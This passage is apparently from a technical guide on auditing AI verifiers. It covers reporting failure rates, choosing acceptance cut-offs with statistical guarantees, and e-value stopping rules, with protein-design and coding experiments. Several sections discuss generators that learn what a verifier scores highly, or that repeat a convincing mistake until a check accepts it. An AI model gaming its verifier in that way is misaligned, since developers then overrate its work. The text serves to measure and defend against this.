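High agreement with human raters doesn't by itself justify using a judge's raw scores to compare systems. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, the risk of a false finding was highest when common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because, when a judge has little random error, even a slight bias towards one system can produce a statistically significant difference.

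### What to report

Only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers in a survey that Arawjo cites reported any statistics. A report on the gap between V and S needs enough detail for a reader to recalculate the failure rate and judge what it covers. For the 5,000 programs above, a report could look like this, with invented figures where the example gave none:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Verifier and cut-off | Reward model version 3, scores of 4.2 or more, fixed before the audit |
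| Outputs and share rated highly | 50,000 programs, one per task, of which 5,000 (10%) were above the cut-off |
| External test and pass mark | All hidden tests, run once and never used for training or tuning |
| Observed failures | 600 of 5,000 (12%) |
| Careful review | A random 200 of the 5,000, of which 18 were wrong; two engineers agreed on 191 |
| Errors of the external test | Among the 200, it caught 14 of 18 wrong programs and failed 6 of 182 right ones |
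| Corrected top-score failure rate | 10.2% (95% interval about 7% to 13%), by PPI++ |
| Failing mass | About 1% of all programs |
| Comparison with the rest | 124 of 200 lower-rated programs (62%) failed the hidden tests, uncorrected |
| Missing verdicts | 60 programs timed out and counted as failures; without them, 10.9% failed |

A report should list the number of missing verdicts separately, because the choice between counting timeouts as failures and leaving them out can change the result by a point or more, as it does here. A report that compares generators should also give the test's error rates for each one, since Fiedler's example shows the risk of applying the same correction to all of them. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends documenting every change to the test procedure and its effect on the results.

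If the system trains against V, the test needs more than one failure rate. Wan and colleagues recommend measuring the verifier's errors on outputs from both the first and the last version of the generator. They also suggest dividing the gain in an independent score by the gain in V. If training raises V by 20 points and the independent score by 5, on the same scale, the ratio is 0.25, so only a quarter of the apparent improvement appears in the independent score. The report should give both gains as well as the ratio, because the ratio is unstable when V has barely changed.

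## Accepting outputs with a guaranteed limit on failures

An audit measures how often highly rated outputs fail. A developer can also use the audited outputs to look for a cut-off on V that keeps the failure rate below a level users can tolerate. The cut-off lowers the failure rate by making the system accept fewer outputs, not by improving the verifier.

### Choosing a cut-off from labelled outputs

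Suppose a developer has 1,000 outputs with known results on the external test and wants at most 10% of accepted outputs to fail. Three cut-offs give these results:

| Cut-off on V | Accepted | Failed | Failure rate | 95% upper limit | Chance of so few failures if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.8 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.7 | 300 | 24 | 8% | 11.1% | 14% |

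A true failure rate of 10% can't be ruled out at the cut-off of 0.7. The observed rate is 8%, but a true rate of 10% would produce 24 or fewer failures about 14% of the time. The upper limit is below 10% only for the cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.9, and 0.8 accepts twice as many outputs as 0.9.

If the cut-off is fixed in advance, a 95% upper limit on the failure rate will fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time. Trying several cut-offs and keeping the most lenient one that passes loses this guarantee, because it again uses the same data to choose and to measure. With 20 independent tests of cut-offs whose true failure rates were all 10%, the chance of at least one false pass would be 64%. The chance is lower when the cut-offs accept overlapping sets of outputs.

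*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests a separate hypothesis for each cut-off, that its failure rate exceeds the target. When the outcome is pass or fail, the p-values can be those in the last column of the table. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of cut-offs. With three cut-offs, a p-value must be 1.7% or less, so no cut-off passes and the developer accepts no outputs.

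Fixed-sequence testing is less wasteful. The developer chooses an order before seeing the data, usually from the strictest cut-off to the most lenient, tests each cut-off at the full 5% level, and stops at the first one that fails. Here 0.9 and 0.8 pass and 0.7 fails, so the developer uses 0.8. This needs no further correction, because a mistake can happen only if the first unsafe cut-off passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

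Conformal risk control offers a different guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, assume a loss between 0 and *B* that can only fall as the rule gets stricter. If the loss is 1 for an output that the system accepts and the external test fails, and 0 otherwise, their method picks the most lenient cut-off with

$$\frac{\text{failures among accepted outputs} + 1}{n+1} \le \text{target},$$

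where *n* is the number of labelled outputs. At the cut-off of 0.7, the left side is 25/1,001, or 2.5%. This limits the failing mass, because the denominator counts all outputs.

The method can't be applied in the same way to the top-score failure rate, because a stricter cut-off can remove a larger share of the right outputs than of the wrong ones, which raises the failure rate among those that remain. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss can rise in this way, their rule can give an average loss arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target.

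The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration samples. In a test on images of gut polyps with a target of 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Many splits therefore had losses above 10%, though some of the spread came from the limited number of test images. *Learn then Test* instead gives a stated confidence, such as 95%, that the chosen cut-off meets the target.

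### When the generator reacts to the verifier

Both methods assume that new outputs resemble the labelled ones. If a coding agent uses its test results to revise its program until it passes, the accepted program may look very different from the first attempts that the developer labelled.

Even without that shift, a low error rate per attempt gives little protection to a system that keeps trying, as with the ceiling on resampling. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, consider tasks that a system can't solve, where every acceptance is a mistake. If a wrong output has at least a 5% chance of passing in each round, whatever happened earlier, their bound puts the chance of a false acceptance at 39% or more within ten rounds and 78% or more within 30.

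Hegazy and colleagues deal with this by comparing whole runs. A run is a fixed number of rounds, each with one proposal and one verifier score. The developer collects past runs and labels every proposal in them with the external test. Within a run, proposals may depend on earlier scores in any way, as long as the runs are independent and the new run comes from the same distribution as the past ones.

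They limit the false discovery rate, the average share of a run's accepted proposals that are wrong. A run that accepts nothing counts as zero, so the share of all accepted proposals that are wrong can be higher than this rate. Suppose the system accepts at most one proposal per run, and half the runs accept nothing. A false discovery rate of 10% then allows 20% of the accepted proposals to be wrong. A developer who cares about the top-score failure rate has to divide the false discovery rate by the share of runs that accept something.

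### Evidence as a bet

For each proposal, Hegazy and colleagues calculate an e-value, a measure of the evidence against the hypothesis that the proposal is wrong. An e-value is never negative, and its average is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. A wrong proposal therefore gets an e-value of 20 or more at most 5% of the time, since otherwise the average would exceed 1. The name is a few years old, but statisticians have used the idea in other forms for most of a century, according to Ramdas and Wang (*Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, 2024).

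*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains e-values in terms of gambling. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler can't make money on average, so a large fortune is evidence that it is false.

The bet is on which score belongs to the new proposal. At round 12, for example, the developer takes the round-12 scores of all the logged proposals that turned out to be wrong, adds the new proposal's score, and shuffles them. (The method can use each proposal's last few scores instead of one.) A bettor spreads one dollar over the shuffled scores and receives the amount placed on the new proposal's score, multiplied by the number of scores. If the new proposal is also wrong, its score is equally likely to be in any position, so the average payout is one dollar.

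The best strategy bets in proportion to the likelihood ratio *L*, which is how much more common a score is among right proposals than among wrong ones. With *N* logged wrong proposals, the payout is

$$E = (N+1)\,\frac{L_{\text{new}}}{L_{\text{new}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i}.$$

If 99 logged wrong proposals have an average ratio of 1 and the new score has a ratio of 20, the e-value is 100 × 20/119 = 16.8. Developers have to estimate *L* from the logs, but a poor estimate only tends to lower the e-values of correct proposals. The average e-value for a wrong proposal stays at 1 as long as the estimation procedure treats the new score the same way as the logged wrong ones.

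Comparing scores from the same round is sensible. If wrong proposals tend to score higher in later rounds because the generator has learned what the verifier scores highly, the logged wrong proposals from those rounds also score higher, so the same score is weaker evidence that a proposal is correct.

### Limiting wrong acceptances over a whole run

A run with 30 rounds has 30 chances to accept something wrong, so the method divides its error budget among them. Let δ be the target false discovery rate, and give each round *s* a weight *γₛ*, with all the weights adding up to 1. The rule, which Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2024), in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, developed, accepts the largest possible group of *k* proposals whose e-values all satisfy

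$$E_s \ge \frac{1}{\delta\,\gamma_s\,k}.$$

With ten rounds, equal weights and a target of 10%, the system accepts a single proposal only if its e-value is at least 100, but it accepts two together if each has an e-value of at least 50. If round 3 produces an e-value of 60, the system accepts nothing yet. If round 7 then produces 55, it accepts both proposals.

Each wrong proposal in an accepted group of *k* adds 1/*k* to the share that is wrong, and the rule ensures that 1/*k* is at most δ*γₛEₛ*. Wrong proposals have an average e-value of at most 1, and the weights add up to 1, so the average share that is wrong is at most δ. This proof does not require the rounds to be independent, so the generator can adapt freely. The same bound covers the accepted group at every round, so the developer may also stop the run at any point.

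### Calibrating the error budget

The rule is often far too cautious. With 30 equal weights and a target of 5%, a proposal needs an e-value of 600 to be accepted alone. An e-value calculated from 199 logged runs can't exceed 200, so the system could never accept just one proposal, however good its score.

Hegazy and colleagues therefore multiply all the weights by a common factor and use a second set of labelled runs to find how large the factor can be. They replay each of these runs with each candidate factor and record the highest share of wrong acceptances up to the stopping point. Once the factor exceeds 1, the proof above no longer applies. The guarantee then depends entirely on these calibration runs, and the e-values serve as a well-designed score for deciding what to accept.

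Ordinary conformal risk control doesn't work here, because a larger factor can reduce the loss. Suppose a run's fourth proposal is right and its ninth is wrong but has a higher e-value. If the system needs only one proposal, it accepts the ninth when the factor is small, but accepts the fourth and stops when the factor is larger.

A simple repair treats each factor as if its loss were the worst found at that factor or any smaller one. Hegazy and colleagues instead build up a set *C* of factors, working from the largest down. A factor joins the set if

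$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\ \max_{m \in C}\ \ell_i(m) \le \delta,$$

where *ℓᵢ*(*m*) is the loss of run *i* with factor *m*, and the set includes the factor under consideration. The sum covers the *n* calibration runs and the new run, whose losses nobody knows. The method therefore uses the largest factor that would join the set whatever those losses turned out to be. If there is none, the system accepts nothing. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, takes another route, which requires the choice of factor to be stable when one run is added or removed.

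Hegazy and colleagues tested the full procedure in a simulation where the verifier gradually shifts its reward from the right region of a plane to a neighbouring wrong one over 50 rounds. With a target of 10%, the average share of wrong acceptances was 8.2% with their calibration and 8.5% with the simple repair. Without calibration, it was far below the target. Their calibration got closer to the target than the simple repair only at more lenient targets, so at strict ones much of the practical benefit seems to come from using any calibration.

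### The protein-design experiment

The more realistic test used two protein generators, RFdiffusion and Proteina. Each had to design a protein around a motif, a short segment whose shape must be preserved. Each run had 30 rounds of eight candidate structures. From the second round on, four candidates continued from a partly finished version of the previous winner, and four started from scratch.

Another model, ProteinMPNN, wrote eight amino-acid sequences for each structure, and ESMFold predicted how each sequence would fold. The internal verifier's score rewarded ESMFold's confidence and penalized differences from the intended structure, most heavily in the motif. The highest-scoring of the 64 sequences was selected for that round.

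ESMFold made 1,920 predictions to choose the 30 winners of each run, and AlphaFold 3 then tested those winners as the external benchmark. A design passed if AlphaFold 3's prediction matched the motif to within 0.75 ångströms and the rest of the backbone to within 1.5 ångströms, and met two minimum confidence scores. Hegazy and colleagues chose these thresholds, and the weights in the verifier's score, by judgement.

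The researchers collected 300 labelled runs from each generator. To test the method on one run, they hid its labels and used 199 of the others to calculate e-values and 100 to calibrate the budget. They tried target false discovery rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, and let the system accept up to one, five or ten designs per run.

Raising the target increased both the number of accepted designs and the share of them that failed AlphaFold 3. Allowing more designs per run made little difference to the failure rate. Hegazy and colleagues plot these results but don't state the achieved rates or the number of acceptances, and they don't compare their stopping rule with any other. An obvious baseline would be a single cut-off on the ESMFold score, calibrated on the same logged runs with *Learn then Test*. Without that baseline, readers can't tell from the experiment whether their more complex rule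 accepts more good designs.

The test runs were also very similar to the logged ones. The 300 runs came from only ten design tasks, two of which shared a motif, and each task had 30 combinations of lengths for the surrounding protein, so every test run had at least 29 others with the same motif. This similarity satisfies the method's assumption, but a laboratory would often want to design around a new motif.

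The guarantee covers only the share of accepted designs that fail AlphaFold 3, which is a predictor, and nobody made these proteins in a laboratory. If 10% of accepted designs fail AlphaFold 3 and a fifth of those that pass would fail in the laboratory, then at least 18% of accepted designs would fail in the laboratory, and 28% would if AlphaFold 3's rejections are all correct.

Laboratory data on a related task give some reason for caution. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared several structure predictors with laboratory results for proteins designed to bind a target. When each predictor kept its top 1% of designs, the predictors found largely different sets of true binders. These results don't give AlphaFold 3's error rate in the experiment, because binding a target is different from folding into the intended shape.

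### A coding experiment with baselines

Cho and Sun's experiment includes the numbers and comparisons that the protein study lacks, but its guarantee is different. It limits the chance that the system accepts any program on a task it can't solve. It doesn't guarantee that the system will wait for a correct program on a task it can solve.

Their method compares each score with high scores that wrong programs received in the past. It turns each round's comparison into a bet and multiplies the winnings across rounds. The system accepts the current program when the running product reaches 1/δ, which is 10 for a target of 10%. *Adaptive Learn-then-Test* (Zecchin, Park and Simeone, 2025) uses the same kind of running product to stop testing candidate settings early, which saves labels.

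Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote ten programs in turn for each of 178 short Python tasks, with 30 visible tests as the verifier and 70 hidden ones as the external test. It produced at least one right program for 148 tasks and none for the other 30, which Cho and Sun counted as unsolvable. Their reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| Stopping rule | Unsolvable tasks with an acceptance (of 30) | Solvable tasks with an acceptance (of 148) | Accepted programs that were wrong |
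|---|---|---|---|
| Running total, 5% target | 0 | 110 | 1 of 110 |
| Running total, 10% target | 0 | 114 | 0 of 114 |
| Single-round test, 10% target | 0 | 0 | None accepted |
| Single-round test, 20% target | 2 | 147 | 6 of 149 |
| Stop when the score is high and stable | 7 | 138 | 11 of 145 |
| Stop when the model is confident | 23 | 116 | 37 of 139 |

The single-round test accepted nothing at the 10% target because 24 of the 170 scores in the pool were perfect, so even a program that passes every visible test gets a p-value of 25/171, or 14.6%. The running total can still build up enough evidence from repeated perfect scores, which took about six rounds on average at this target. It delivered 20 fewer right programs than the stable-score rule but avoided that rule's 11 wrong ones. Zero false acceptances on only 30 unsolvable tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%.

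One of those tasks shows how a blind spot can defeat the method. The model kept writing wrong programs that passed 96.7% of the visible tests, and each one multiplied the running total by about 1.19. After ten rounds the total was 5.5, still below 10. At the same pace it would have passed 10 in the fourteenth round, and the system would have accepted a wrong program. The proof assumes that on an unsolvable task a high score is no more likely than in a random draw from the pool, whatever the earlier scores were. A generator that repeats one convincing mistake breaks this assumption, and the total then grows as if each repeat were new evidence.

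### Where the guarantees stop

All these guarantees depend on the new runs resembling the logged ones. Retraining the generator, changing the verifier or moving to harder tasks voids them until the developer has collected and labelled new runs. In the protein experiment, that would mean another 9,000 AlphaFold 3 predictions for each generator. Even small mismatches compound over a run. Under Cho and Sun's bound, a 10% limit rises to 26% after ten rounds if one round can multiply the total by at most 5 and the distribution of p-values is off by 2 percentage points.

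Even when the runs match, the false discovery rate is an average over them. If a fifth of runs involve difficult tasks, the system can meet a 10% target even though half of the outputs it accepts on those tasks are wrong. A developer who knows which tasks are difficult could calibrate them separately, but would need enough labelled runs of each kind.

A strict target may leave the system unable to accept any outputs. Hegazy and colleagues' calibration has to allow for the new run being completely wrong, so with *n* calibration runs it can't guarantee a target below 1/(*n* + 1). With 100 runs, the minimum is about 1%, and reaching it requires a factor that caused essentially no wrong acceptances in any of those runs.

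More labelled runs remove that obstacle, but they can't make up for a verifier that gives right and wrong outputs similar scores. Cho and Sun prove that the acceptance rate on solvable tasks can exceed the rate on unsolvable ones by at most the total variation distance between the two sets of records. This distance is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If it is 0.3 and the developer allows false acceptances on 10% of unsolvable tasks, no stopping rule based on those records can accept outputs on more than 40% of solvable tasks.
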